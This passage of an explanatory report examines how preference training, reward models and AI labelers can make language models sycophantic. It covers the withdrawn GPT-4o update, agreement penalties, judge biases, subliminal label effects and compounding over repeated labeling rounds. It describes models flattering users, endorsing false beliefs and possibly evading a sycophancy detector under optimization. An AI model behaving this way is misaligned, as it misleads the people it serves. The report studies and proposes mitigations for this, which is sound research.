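The models' developers didn't use a separate preference model, but the results still show what happens when developers optimize a policy on preference data.

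The results also fit the theory fairly well. Yang and colleagues used the models' activations to estimate how sycophantic each response in the preference data was. For all three model families, the chosen responses were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones. But SmolLM3 sided with users' opinions 91.8% of the time both before and after preference training. With p that high, p(1 − p) is only about 0.08.

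The starting rate can't explain why some scores fell. On the test of whether a model abandons a correct answer, preference training raised the rate slightly for OLMo 3 but lowered it for Tülu 3, another open model, from 50.9% to 45.1%. Yao and colleagues found the same pattern with a different test. Preference training made Tülu 3 less likely to give in to a user who objected without giving a reason, but made OLMo-2 more likely to. Similar training methods had opposite effects, which suggests that the direction depends on the preference data.

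Yang and colleagues studied models with no more than 8 billion parameters, and larger models could behave differently. Much of the supervised data also came from stronger assistants that had already been through preference training. The sycophancy in that data may therefore come partly from that earlier training, which would make preference training look less important than it is.

### The GPT-4o update

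In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable and had changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

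In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the new version, besides flattering people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

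The theory shows how this could happen without any signal becoming more biased. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores endorsing responses 0.4 lower than corrections and the user-feedback signal scores them 1.0 higher. With only the primary signal and a β of 2, training lowers the policy's rate of endorsing responses from 30% to 16%. If the primary signal instead gets 60% of the weight and user feedback gets 40%, with both signals' scores unchanged, the combined gap becomes +0.16 and the same training raises the rate from 30% to 37%.

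OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off," but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company launched the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

The episode is good evidence that optimizing for user approval can make a widely used assistant more sycophantic, but much weaker evidence that a preference model amplifies the sycophancy in its labels. OpenAI has said that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable responses, so the bias is at least partly in people's ratings. The favorable trial results fit that explanation, since those users were also judging responses in the moment.

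OpenAI also didn't publish the results of adding or removing each change separately, so the role of the thumbs-up signal remains uncertain. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

According to OpenAI, the primary reward signal restrained sycophancy until the update weakened the signal's influence. If anything, this is evidence against the idea that every learned reward favors flattery.

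### Penalizing agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a way to stop optimization from increasing sycophancy. They require the trained policy to endorse false beliefs in prompts no more often than the base policy did. Among the policies that meet this requirement, they look for the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

Their Theorem 6 proves that there is exactly one such policy. Developers can reach it by subtracting a fixed amount λ from the score of every endorsing response:

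λ = the larger of 0 and (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

As before, m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of endorsing responses and corrections. In the running example, m₁ / m₀ is e¹ and β is 2, so λ is 0.5. This cancels the gap exactly, so the policy's rate of endorsing the myth stays at 30% instead of rising to 54%. If the preference model already favors corrections, λ is 0 and training is unchanged.

The penalty lowers the reward of every endorsing response by the same amount, so training still favors the clearest and best-written responses within each group. Cruder approaches, such as reducing β, would also give up some of the improvement in helpfulness.

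The penalty is hard to apply because the ideal λ differs from prompt to prompt. Shapira and colleagues suggest a single λ for all prompts that contain false beliefs, which keeps the average rate of sycophancy from rising but not the rate on every prompt. If one prompt has a gap of 0.5 and another a gap of 0.1, then with a shared penalty of 0.3, training still favors endorsing the false belief on the first prompt and favors correcting it on the second.

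Developers would also need to know which users hold false beliefs, because the same penalty would otherwise discourage the policy from agreeing with users who are right. Fein and colleagues similarly couldn't remove deference to wrong suggestions without losing agreement with correct ones. The agreement detector would also be imperfect, and a policy under strong optimization might learn to endorse beliefs in ways that the detector misses.

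Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their penalty. They cite an earlier experiment as support, by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, who subtracted a sycophancy score from a preference model's score:

new score = original score − λ × sycophancy score

The sycophancy score came from a linear probe, a small classifier that Papadatos and Freedman trained on the preference model's internal activations to tell sycophantic responses from others. They then set λ so that the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the original score.

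The test of the penalty used feedback on 300 poems. After the user said they liked or disliked a poem, an open language model wrote up to 32 comments on it, and the preference model chose the best one. The measure of sycophancy was how much more often the comments became more positive when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it. As the number of comments to choose from grew, this gap widened with the original preference model, UltraRM, and narrowed with the penalty.

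So optimization doesn't have to increase sycophancy, at least for feedback on poems. The preference model's activations contained enough information to reverse the increase, which is consistent with what Sharma and colleagues found when they asked their preference model for truthful responses.

The experiment doesn't test Shapira and colleagues' proposal very closely, though. Whether a poem is good isn't usually a matter of true or false, and the probe's score can be negative, so it rewards responses that seem unsycophantic as well as penalizing ones that seem sycophantic. Papadatos and Freedman also left the effect on overall response quality for future work. They warn that probes can be brittle, and that outsiders can't use the method on most leading systems because developers don't release their preference models.

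Shapira and colleagues' penalty is designed only to keep sycophancy from rising above its level before preference training. SmolLM3 already sided with users' opinions 91.8% of the time at that point, and even a perfect penalty would have allowed that rate to continue.

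## AI systems as labelers

Developers can penalize agreement to correct a preference model that has already learned to favor it. They can also change the source of the labels by having a language model, instead of people, choose between responses. If the preference model favors agreement because people do, an AI labeler might not have the same bias.

Whether AI labels reduce sycophancy depends on how often the AI labeler itself favors sycophantic responses. The theorem that links people's choices to a preference model's scores uses only the probability that each response wins, so it also applies to an AI's choices. Suppose an AI judge gives the response that endorses the brain myth a 60% chance of winning. An ideal preference model that learns from the judge will also predict 60%, whatever people would have chosen. The AI labels make the scores more sycophantic than human labels would if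 45% of people would have picked that response, and less sycophantic if 75% would have.

### From a written constitution to a machine's score

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. Developers write a list of principles, called the constitution. The assistant drafts a response, criticizes the draft based on a principle and rewrites it, and the developers fine-tune the assistant on the rewrites. A language model then compares pairs of new responses and picks the one that fits a principle better, and the developers train a preference model on these choices.

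In the original work, and later with Claude 2, the AI comparisons covered only harmlessness. Flattery and agreement with mistakes mostly arise in responses meant to be helpful, so humans still provided the labels that matter most for sycophancy.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI labels could replace human ones. They gave PaLM 2, a Google language model, some instructions, a prompt and two responses, and asked which response was better. They used the probabilities it gave to answering "1" and "2" as the label. They showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the model tended to favor a response for its position.

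For example, the judge might give the endorsing response a 70% chance when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is a soft label of 60%, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.41. Training a smaller model on many such labels passes on the judge's preferences, a process called distillation. The soft label reflects the judge's confidence, which may differ from the share of people who would choose the response.

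Lee and colleagues also tried training without a preference model. The judge instead rates each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the judge gives a 30% chance to 7, 50% to 8 and 20% to 9, the average before rescaling is 7.9. This avoids a problem with ordinary preference models, which learn from the starting policy's responses and become less reliable as the policy changes. It also removes one place where sycophancy could grow, because no second model has to learn from the judge's labels. However, the policy then optimizes directly for the judge's ratings, including any bias in them.

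In these results, AI feedback looked like a good substitute for human labels. For helpful dialogue, human evaluators preferred the AI-trained policy to the starting model 63% of the time, compared with 64% for the policy trained on human labels. When evaluators compared the two policies directly, they chose the AI-trained one 52% of the time, which was not significantly different from 50%. On harmlessness, 88% of the AI-trained policy's responses were rated harmless, against 76% for the human-trained policy.

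Lee and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, and these results provide little evidence about it, because a policy that agrees more will win more comparisons if evaluators like agreement.

### What developers do now

AI labels have since become routine. The Manning edition of Lambert's textbook describes language models generating prompts, writing responses, labeling preferences and filtering data throughout modern training. Responses from stronger models have largely replaced human-written ones in instruction tuning, but human data remains important at the frontier of what models can do. In *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, Lambert gives cost and speed as reasons for the change and adds that synthetic data only worked for this stage of training once GPT-4-class models were available.

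Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, conclude that human feedback still dominates alignment, and they describe AI feedback as replacing or augmenting it. Many preference models probably learn from both human and AI labels, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell which source a given model's bias came from.

### Why AI labelers might be less sycophantic

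Developers can tell an AI judge what to value. Sharma and colleagues got less sycophantic choices from a preference model by inserting a request for truthful responses before the conversation. Crowdworkers can get the same instruction, but a person who doesn't know that the ten percent figure is a myth would have to look it up to follow the instruction, while a strong language model usually knows already.

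An AI judge also has no stake in the user's approval. People who ask about the brain myth may believe it themselves and choose the response that confirms it. The AI judge didn't write the prompt and isn't defending its own opinion, which should remove the part of the human bias that comes from raters preferring responses that agree with them.

Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback from explicit rules or AI oversight, because they trace sycophancy to human preferences and not to a failure of reward modeling. Their analysis shows that a bias in the labels will carry over to the reward model's scores, but they didn't measure the bias of any AI labeler, so AI feedback may not reduce sycophancy. The prompted judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favored flattery far more often than people did. Nobody had told these judges to prefer accuracy, so better instructions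 might have helped.

An AI judge with no stake in the answer could still favor agreement. Some raters may favor agreement just because it seems supportive, and the judge could have learned the same preference.

### Where an AI judge gets its preferences

Most of the capable AI judges are assistants that developers have already trained partly on human approval. Lee and colleagues instead used PaLM 2 judges that had been through instruction tuning but not reinforcement learning. Skipping reinforcement learning offers little protection against sycophancy, though. Yang and colleagues found that open models had acquired nearly all their sycophancy by the end of supervised fine-tuning, which often uses responses from assistants that have already been through preference training.

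Developers may also select for the human bias toward flattery when they choose an AI judge. Lee and colleagues compared judges and instructions by how often the AI's choice matched a person's. The largest version of PaLM 2 matched on 78.0% of summaries, and the smallest on 62.7%. By this standard, the best possible judge would reproduce every human preference, including any preference for flattery.

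How often an AI judge matches human labels is too coarse a measure to detect sycophancy. In HH-RLHF, only about 15% of response pairs differ in unwarranted agreement, and people choose the agreeing response in 58% of those. A judge that always chose the agreeing response would match people on 58% of these pairs, and one that never did would match on 42%. If the two judges did equally well on all other pairs, their match rates over the whole dataset would differ by only about 2.4 points. With Lee and colleagues' best instructions for helpfulness, the AI judge matched people 69.1% of the time, but that figure barely indicates whether it favored agreeing responses.

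### Noisy people and consistent machines

As a rule of thumb, according to the Manning edition of Lambert's book, human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. Collecting more data averages out noise but not bias.

Suppose 45% of people would choose the endorsing response on a certain kind of pair, and an AI judge always gives it 60%. With 100 human labels, the observed share will usually fall between 35% and 55%. With 10,000, it will usually fall within about one percentage point of 45%. Collecting more labels from the judge doesn't move their average from 60%. The judge is more repeatable, but after only about a dozen labels, human labels become the better guide to people's preferences because their typical error drops below the judge's 15 points.

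The rule treats human choices as the target, though. Human labels record those choices with low bias, but in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena people choose unwarranted agreement somewhat more often than not. If the target is a response that corrects false beliefs, human labels are also biased, and collecting more of them won't remove that bias either.

Inconsistent human labels may be biased in a particular direction, not just noisy. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often have no settled opinion and form one on the spot from cues in the question. In two datasets, they found that inconsistent annotators erred in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This finding concerns harm, not sycophancy, but it weakens the idea that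 human mistakes cancel out with enough labels.

Asking an AI judge the same question repeatedly doesn't help much. When Lee and colleagues sampled several written explanations from their judge for each pair of responses and averaged the resulting preferences, the judge agreed with people less often. Averaging worked for position bias because showing the pair in both orders reversed the direction of the error. Sycophancy needs a similar method, such as asking for judgments with and without the user's opinion in the prompt.

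A consistent error in AI labels can also spread beyond the task that was labeled. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced gender stereotypes into AI preferences between job recommendations, and trained five conventional preference models on the altered labels. As the share of stereotyped labels rose, so did the share of stereotyped recommendations from policies trained with those preference models. The bias also appeared in film recommendations, which the altered labels didn't cover.

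Consistency has an advantage, however. An error that appears every time is easier to find and subtract than one that comes and goes.

### When a judge rewards style over correctness

The clearest evidence of damage from AI labels comes from an older Tencent experiment, *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). It used ChatGPT to rank nine responses to each of about 18,500 prompts, then trained a preference model and a policy on the rankings. Human evaluators preferred the new policy's responses more often than the old policy's, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 points.

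Li and colleagues attribute the improved preference to style and the lower satisfaction to responses that were less correct and truthful. They compared samples of 500 labels from each main category with human judgments. ChatGPT picked the right winner 78% of the time on open-ended questions, 56% on mathematics, and 48% on multiple-choice questions, where it did no better than chance. When ChatGPT couldn't tell which answer was right, it tended to favor the more detailed and appealing one.

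The judge was then given the correct answers. It checked whether each response reached the right answer, ranked correct responses above incorrect ones, and only then compared the reasoning. Accuracy rose to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple-choice questions. Training on these labels raised satisfaction by 2.08 points over the starting model.

The satisfaction figures are fragile because the evaluation had only 240 prompts. A drop of 4.58 points is a net loss of 11 responses, and a rise of 2.08 points is a net gain of 5. The label checks are much stronger evidence. ChatGPT was a far weaker judge than the best models of 2026, which can solve most of these problems themselves.

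Li and colleagues weren't studying sycophancy, but a judge that rewards polish when it can't check the facts would also reward a polished defense of the brain myth. Their remedy suits claims like this one, for which developers can supply a correct answer, but it doesn't help with responses about a cover letter or a quarrel between friends.

### A judge that had read the rules

A constitution that discourages sycophancy should be a good test of whether instructions can prevent it. Gaebler and colleagues used the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. Their main aim was to build a preference model whose reasons developers could read and adjust.

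Claude Opus 4.7 turned the constitution into a rubric of 329 behaviors, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. The experiments used 89 that varied enough between responses or that the researchers wanted to adjust. Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each acted as labeler. With the full constitution in its prompt, the labeler picked the best of several responses, then the best of those remaining, and so on until it had ranked them all. The same model also scored each response on the 89 behaviors.

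Gaebler and colleagues then fitted a preference model of the form

score = w₁ × behavior₁ + w₂ × behavior₂ + … + w₈₉ × behavior₈₉

choosing the weights that best predicted the labeler's rankings. The method extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer rankings, and it resembles the regression that Sharma and colleagues ran on human labels. A positive weight means that, with the other scores equal, the labeler ranked responses higher when they showed more of the behavior.

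The rubric's first definition of sycophancy relied on features such as praise. Gaebler and colleagues replaced it because praise can be deserved, and training against it might only make an assistant colder. Under the new definition, the grader removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a fresh response from the model, and measures how far the original response moved toward what the user wanted to hear. For example, if the model rates a poem three out of five without knowing the user's opinion, but five when the user says they love it, the second rating has moved toward the user's opinion.

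The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma ranked sycophantic responses higher, other things being equal, even when given a document that discourages sycophancy.

Gaebler and colleagues give only the direction of these weights in the text, so the effect can't be compared with the 0.24 log-odds for agreement in the human data. The estimate also rests on just 800 rankings per labeler, to which the model had to fit 89 weights. Only 200 of those rankings came from the task designed to elicit sycophancy. When behaviors tend to occur together, the model can credit one with another's effect. Gemma's scoring was also imperfect, though random mistakes would usually push a weight toward zero.

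No people ranked the same responses, so the result doesn't show that Gemma was more sycophantic than people. Gaebler and colleagues collected their rankings with the constitution in the prompt, so the result also doesn't show that the constitution had no effect. Gemma's weight might have been even higher without it.

The three labelers read the same constitution and followed the same procedure, but their weights on sycophancy pointed in different directions. Some of this difference could come from the responses, since each model wrote most of the ones it labeled. Still, a developer who writes good instructions and then picks a judge for its price may get labels that favor sycophancy or penalize it. Instructions also had a limited effect in Lee and colleagues' experiments, where changing the wording, adding examples or asking the judge to reason first improved its agreement with people by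 less than three points on each task.

### Changing the weight instead of the instructions

A preference model with readable weights makes the problem easy to correct. Gaebler and colleagues subtracted a penalty:

new score = original score − k × s × (sycophancy + performative independence)

Here s is the spread of the original scores, which puts the penalty on the same scale as those scores, and k sets the penalty's strength. Without the term for performative independence, which means moving away from the user's opinion for show, the penalty could favor contradicting users. If a poem deserves three out of five and the user loves it, the penalty falls on a rating of four or five, and also on a one or two.

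This avoids a difficulty with Shapira and colleagues' penalty, which requires developers to know which users hold false beliefs. Gaebler and colleagues only need to know what the model would have said without hearing the user's opinion. Their approach does rely on the model's neutral judgment. If that judgment is wrong and the user is right, the penalty discourages the model from changing its answer merely because the user disagrees, although the grader is instructed to leave any relevant facts or arguments in the prompt.

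To test the penalty, the researchers had each model write five comments on a poem or mathematical solution, one for each rating from 1 to 5. The adjusted preference model chose the best comment for each of 1,000 texts, and the researchers fine-tuned each model on its chosen comments. They then had the trained model rate new texts twice, once for a user who said they liked the text and once for a user who said they disliked it. The framing gap is the difference between the two average ratings, so a model that ignores the user's opinion has a gap of zero.

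Stronger penalties substantially reduced the gap in all three models. The gap also shrank for arguments, which were left out of training, and at the strongest settings it was smaller than in the existing models Gaebler and colleagues used for comparison. Scores on a test of general knowledge didn't consistently fall as the penalty increased. The models remained somewhat sensitive to the user's opinion, which Gaebler and colleagues attributed partly to grading errors. Even a very large penalty won't exclude a sycophantic comment if the grader gives it a low sycophancy score.

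They also fitted a version of the preference model that could not reward behaviors the rubric marks as undesirable, so the weight on sycophancy had to be zero or negative regardless of the labeler's rankings. Adding a further penalty on sycophancy then gave similar results to before. The constraint alone is weaker than a penalty, because a weight of zero stops rewarding sycophancy without discouraging it. A labeler's preference for agreement could also affect the scores through other behaviors in the rubric, such as warmth.

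This is good evidence that developers can remove much of the sycophancy that a judge's labels would otherwise reward, at least when the feedback comes with a rating. But the optimization was weak because the preference model only chose among five prepared comments. Gaebler and colleagues also trained only one model per setting. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning, which lets a policy search for responses that the grader wrongly scores highly, could produce different results.

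### The same pairs with two sets of labels

The most direct way to compare human and AI labelers is to give them identical pairs. Lee and colleagues did this by training one preference model on a dataset's original human labels and another on AI labels for the same dataset, both starting from the same small version of PaLM 2. They then trained a policy against each, so any difference between the policies should come from the labels.

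A newer study, *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), compares human and synthetic preference data at a fixed budget, for helpfulness and summarization. The human preferences come from existing collections, including HH-RLHF, while the synthetic data consists of new responses from one open model, judged by a larger one, Qwen-3-32B. This is closer to the choice a developer faces, but because both the responses and the labeler change, the comparison can't separate the judge's bias toward sycophancy from differences in the responses. A judge can only reward agreement with the user that appears in the pairs it sees.

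Adding a measurement of sycophancy to Lee and colleagues' design would show whether AI labels add to it. Researchers could train one preference model on the human labels and another on a judge's labels for the same pairs, then run the test already suggested for held-out HH-RLHF pairs on both. Suppose the model trained on human labels predicts that the agreeing response will be preferred about 58% of the time, matching people's choices. If the model trained on the judge's labels predicts 65%, the AI labels have increased the preference for agreement. If it predicts 50%, they have reduced it.

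The researchers would also need to record the judge's own choices on the held-out pairs. If the preference model predicts a 65% rate for the agreeing response and the judge also chose it 65% of the time, the model only reproduced the judge's tilt. If the judge chose it 58% of the time, the extra tilt arose when the model learned from the labels. Because Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS gave such different results under the same constitution, the experiment would need several judges, each tested with and without an instruction against flattery.

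## Repeated AI labeling over several generations of models

Comparing labelers on the same pairs shows how much sycophancy one round of AI labeling adds or removes. Developers repeat the process, though. The assistant that comes out of one round often helps to label the data for the next, so a small preference for agreement could grow each time. The argument that it does grow has five steps:

1. The AI that labels the data now favors responses that agree with the user.
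2. A preference model that learns from these labels favors agreement at least as much.
3. A policy that trains against the preference model becomes more agreeable.
4. When that policy labels the next round of data, it favors agreement more than the previous labeler did.
5. Nothing outside the loop corrects the trend.

Each step is plausible, but the argument fails if any of them is wrong. If the labeler starts out favoring corrections, the same steps would make each generation less sycophantic instead.

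### From the labeler to the policy

AI labelers differ in whether they favor agreement. The prompted judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattery far more often than people did, but of the three models that labeled data under Anthropic's constitution, only Gemma clearly rewarded sycophancy.

A preference model roughly copies its labeler's bias toward sycophancy, but a model that fits the labels badly can weaken or even reverse that bias.

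Labels can also pass on a preference that nobody would notice by reading the responses. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a small language model wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. A second copy of the model, instructed to love a particular animal, acted as judge. The researchers calculated how much this instruction raised the probability that the judge gave to each list, then labeled the list with the largest rise the winner and the one with the smallest rise the loser. A student model trained on these labels moved toward the judge's favorite animal, and it moved away from it when the researchers swapped the winners and losers. The effect was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas.

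The trained student then wrote new lists, the judge labeled them, and the student trained again. In some cases this second round strengthened the preference. But the same biased model judged both rounds and the student never became the judge, so the result only shows that repeated training against a fixed judge can strengthen a trait.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect when the student wrote lists of invented words or numbers and saw only a score for each list. Of the 46 valid combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals they tested, 17 showed a clear shift toward the judge's animal. The shifts were small, and a mid-sized one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

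The closest result on sycophancy itself comes from *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which uses a selection method by Aden-Ali and colleagues. The method measures how much an instruction to behave a certain way raises a teacher model's preference for the chosen response in each existing preference pair. Developers then train only on the pairs that the instruction favors. Training on pairs selected this way made several student models more sycophantic than training on a random subset did, using the public dataset Tulu 2.5. Aden-Ali and colleagues had found that such pairs appear unrelated to the instruction.

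A developer who deletes every openly flattering response could still pass on some of a model's sycophancy by letting that model decide which pairs to keep. This is probably a minor route, because a labeler can pass on sycophancy more directly by choosing an endorsement over a correction. The experiment covered only one round of training, so it doesn't show that the effect grows over generations.

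The next step is the policy, which did not become more agreeable in more than half of Yang and colleagues' comparisons. Shapira and colleagues' formula includes a p(1 − p) factor, so a policy that already agrees nearly all the time can change only a little.

### Agreeing with a user and grading a conversation

The step from a more agreeable policy to a more agreeable labeler is the least certain because the two tasks differ. As an assistant, a model replies to someone who believes the brain myth, but as a judge it reads a developer's instructions and a transcript of a stranger's conversation, then picks one of two existing replies.

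The judge gets its instructions from the developer, not from the person who believes the myth. A model that readily defers to its user might therefore follow a developer's instruction to mark down flattery more reliably than a less deferential model would. For the same reason, its verdict could be biased if the developer hints at the answer they want.

The judge's task is also easier in one respect. An assistant under pressure has to come up with the correction itself, while a judge only needs to recognize that the correction in front of it is better.

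Small changes in format can change how much a model defers, as Yao and colleagues found when they varied where the user's suggestion appeared. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point to another test, SYCON Bench, which measures how quickly a model changes its position under pressure over several turns. An AI judge usually faces no such pressure because the conversation it grades has already ended, so a model that scores worse on SYCON Bench may not grade any differently.

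When one model both writes responses and grades them, training it to write differently might also change how it grades. The best evidence comes from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment with Meta's open model Llama 2 70B. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, scored them out of five, and was trained on pairs made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The new model then repeated the process, so the labeler changed with each generation.

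Yuan and colleagues measured how often the model ranked two responses in the same order as people had. After supervised training on human-written examples, the rate was 65.1%. Adding 1,630 grading examples that the researchers had checked against human rankings raised it to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-training then raised it to 80.4% and 81.7%, although most of the new training pairs didn't look like grading tasks. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became a better judge because it had become better at following instructions in general.

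These results suggest that what a model learns by writing can carry over into grading, but the gains were small, and with only 541 test examples, either could be chance. Direct practice at grading changed the model more than four times as much as both rounds of self-training combined. If sycophancy carries over in the same way, developers' choice of grading examples and instructions would matter more than how agreeable the model is in conversation.

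The experiment also can't show whether the judge became more or less sycophantic, because a preference for responses that agree with the user barely affects how often the judge's choices match people's. The judge could have become better at recognizing relevance and clarity while coming to favor agreement more strongly.

Kim and Choi also found that a model can hold a preference in one task and mostly lose it in another. They trained some judges on direct comparisons between two animals, and the judges kept the resulting preference on new comparisons. But when these judges scored the student's invented words and numbers, the preference was only a quarter to two-fifths as strong as in the original judges. Conversations about false beliefs are much closer to the judge's training than invented words are, so a preference for agreement would probably carry over to them more strongly.

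### Why judges might favor familiar writing

A policy trained to be more agreeable could also favor agreeable responses as a judge, if judges generally prefer text that is predictable to them. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) found that most of the open models it tested favored responses with low perplexity, meaning text that is predictable to the model, more strongly than people did. It made little difference whether the judge had written the response.

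Preference training changes which text is predictable to a model. If training raises a policy's rate of endorsing the brain myth from 30% to 54%, the endorsement has become more probable and the correction less so. A judge that favors predictable text would then favor the endorsement more strongly, even if it had no preference for agreement as such. Wataoka and colleagues didn't test this, and the models in their study were mostly from 2023.

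The best-known result from Wataoka and colleagues is that GPT-4 seemed to strongly prefer its own responses. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its response to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other response. Wataoka and colleagues take the 52-percentage-point difference as the size of the bias.

That is probably a large overestimate. People chose GPT-4's response in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, or 88%, and GPT-4 chose its own in 2,012, or 90%. GPT-4's responses were usually better, so some votes against them probably reflected one person's unusual taste. A fair judge that always picked the response most people prefer would often disagree with those votes and look biased on this measure.

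Newer measurements suggest a smaller effect that depends on the model. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared 12 AI judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. In nine of the 12 combinations where a judge graded responses from its own model family, it favored them by 5.2 to 11.0 points more than annotators and unrelated judges did.

There were exceptions. GPT-4o-mini favored its own responses by 10.0 points but rated those of an older GPT-4 model 7.0 points lower than the comparison judges did, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavored its own. The preference was also larger for overall quality and naturalness than for safety, which suggests it is mostly about style.

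Preference models show a weaker version of this. Fein and colleagues measured, for 4,800 responses, how much more probable each one was under a given language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the scores from five preference models. The correlation averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Some models' styles earned higher scores and others lower ones. They couldn't fully explain the effect or remove it with a simple correction, and they warn that training data full of text from a few model families could teach preference models to reward those families' phrasing.

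An AI judge's preference for the style of its own model family doesn't necessarily strengthen sycophancy. In many pipelines the same policy writes both responses in a pair, so both have the same family's style and the judge has to choose on other grounds. The preference matters more when developers mix responses from several models. It will then favor agreement if the judge's family writes more agreeable responses than the other models, and reduce sycophancy if it writes blunter ones.

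### Checks from outside the loop

The argument also assumes that nothing interrupts the process. Developers add human labels, questions with known answers, and pre-release tests. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days because people noticed the problem after release, but they might not notice a change of one or two points per generation.

Using several AI judges may help less than it seems. In the PRIMEAPE study, Mikhailov and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The five best judges scored 0.46 with one another but 0.28 with people. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five agreed on a verdict that differed from the human annotator's. Judges from the same family agreed about as much as judges from different families, so choosing judges from different companies doesn't make their errors independent.

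These figures need some caution because only one person labeled each comparison, and in more than half of the shared errors the judges picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie. But if several judges favor answers that agree with the user, a majority vote among them will keep that bias.

### A simple model of repeated labeling

Suppose each generation's tilt toward agreement depends on the previous one in a straight line:

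next tilt = g × present tilt + c

Here g is the share of the current tilt that carries over to the next generation, and c is the tilt each round adds from other sources. Each loop in the table starts with a tilt of 0.2 in log-odds, or 55% endorsement. The numbers are illustrative, since no one has estimated g or c for sycophancy.

| Rounds | g = 1.3, c = 0 | g = 0.7, c = 0 | g = 0.7, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
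| 0 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 56% | 53% | 61% |
| 2 | 58% | 52% | 65% |
| 3 | 61% | 52% | 67% |
| 4 | 64% | 51% | 69% |
| 5 | 68% | 51% | 70% |
| In the long run | Approaches 100% | 50% | 73% |

With g above 1 and no outside influence, the tilt grows by a larger amount each round. With g below 1, it settles at c / (1 − g) wherever it started. In the last column, it settles at 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, which corresponds to 73%.

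After five rounds, the compounding loop has reached 68% and the settling loop 70%, so a researcher who measured only the start and the end could easily mistake one for the other. The two differ in their steps between rounds, which grow in the compounding loop (first column) and shrink in the settling loop (last column).

The starting point matters only when g is 1 or more. With g at 1.3 and a starting tilt of −0.2, endorsement falls from 45% to 32% over five rounds. A modest outside correction can also reverse the direction of drift. With g at 1.3 and c at −0.1, a labeler drifts toward corrections if its starting tilt is below about 0.33 and toward agreement if it is above that.

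In a real pipeline, g depends on how hard developers optimize, how much of the policy's agreeableness carries over into its grading, and what share of the labels the AI supplies. As described earlier, training adds β times the score gap to a policy's log-odds of endorsing a false belief. If β is 2 and half of that increase carries over into grading, a tilt of 0.2 in the labels adds 0.2 to the next labeler's tilt. If people supply 30% of the labels, the AI's tilt has only 70% of this effect, and g is about 0.7.

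In the same pipeline, if the human labels have a tilt of 0.2, they contribute 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to c in each round. The next model might also have a tilt of 0.24 as a judge before any preference training, from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Together these give a c of 0.3, the value in the last column of the table. Instructions against flattery, penalties on agreement and questions with known answers would lower c.

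This assumes that each generation starts from a fresh base model. If developers continue training the same model, as Yuan and colleagues did, its old tilt stays and the new training adds to it. In this simple picture, g is above 1 whenever any of the increase carries over into grading. So whether a company starts fresh or keeps training the same model could matter as much as who labels the data.

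### Loops that researchers have run

The most closely related experiments are from 2024 and used models that are now old. None measured sycophancy, but they show what happens to other tendencies over repeated rounds.

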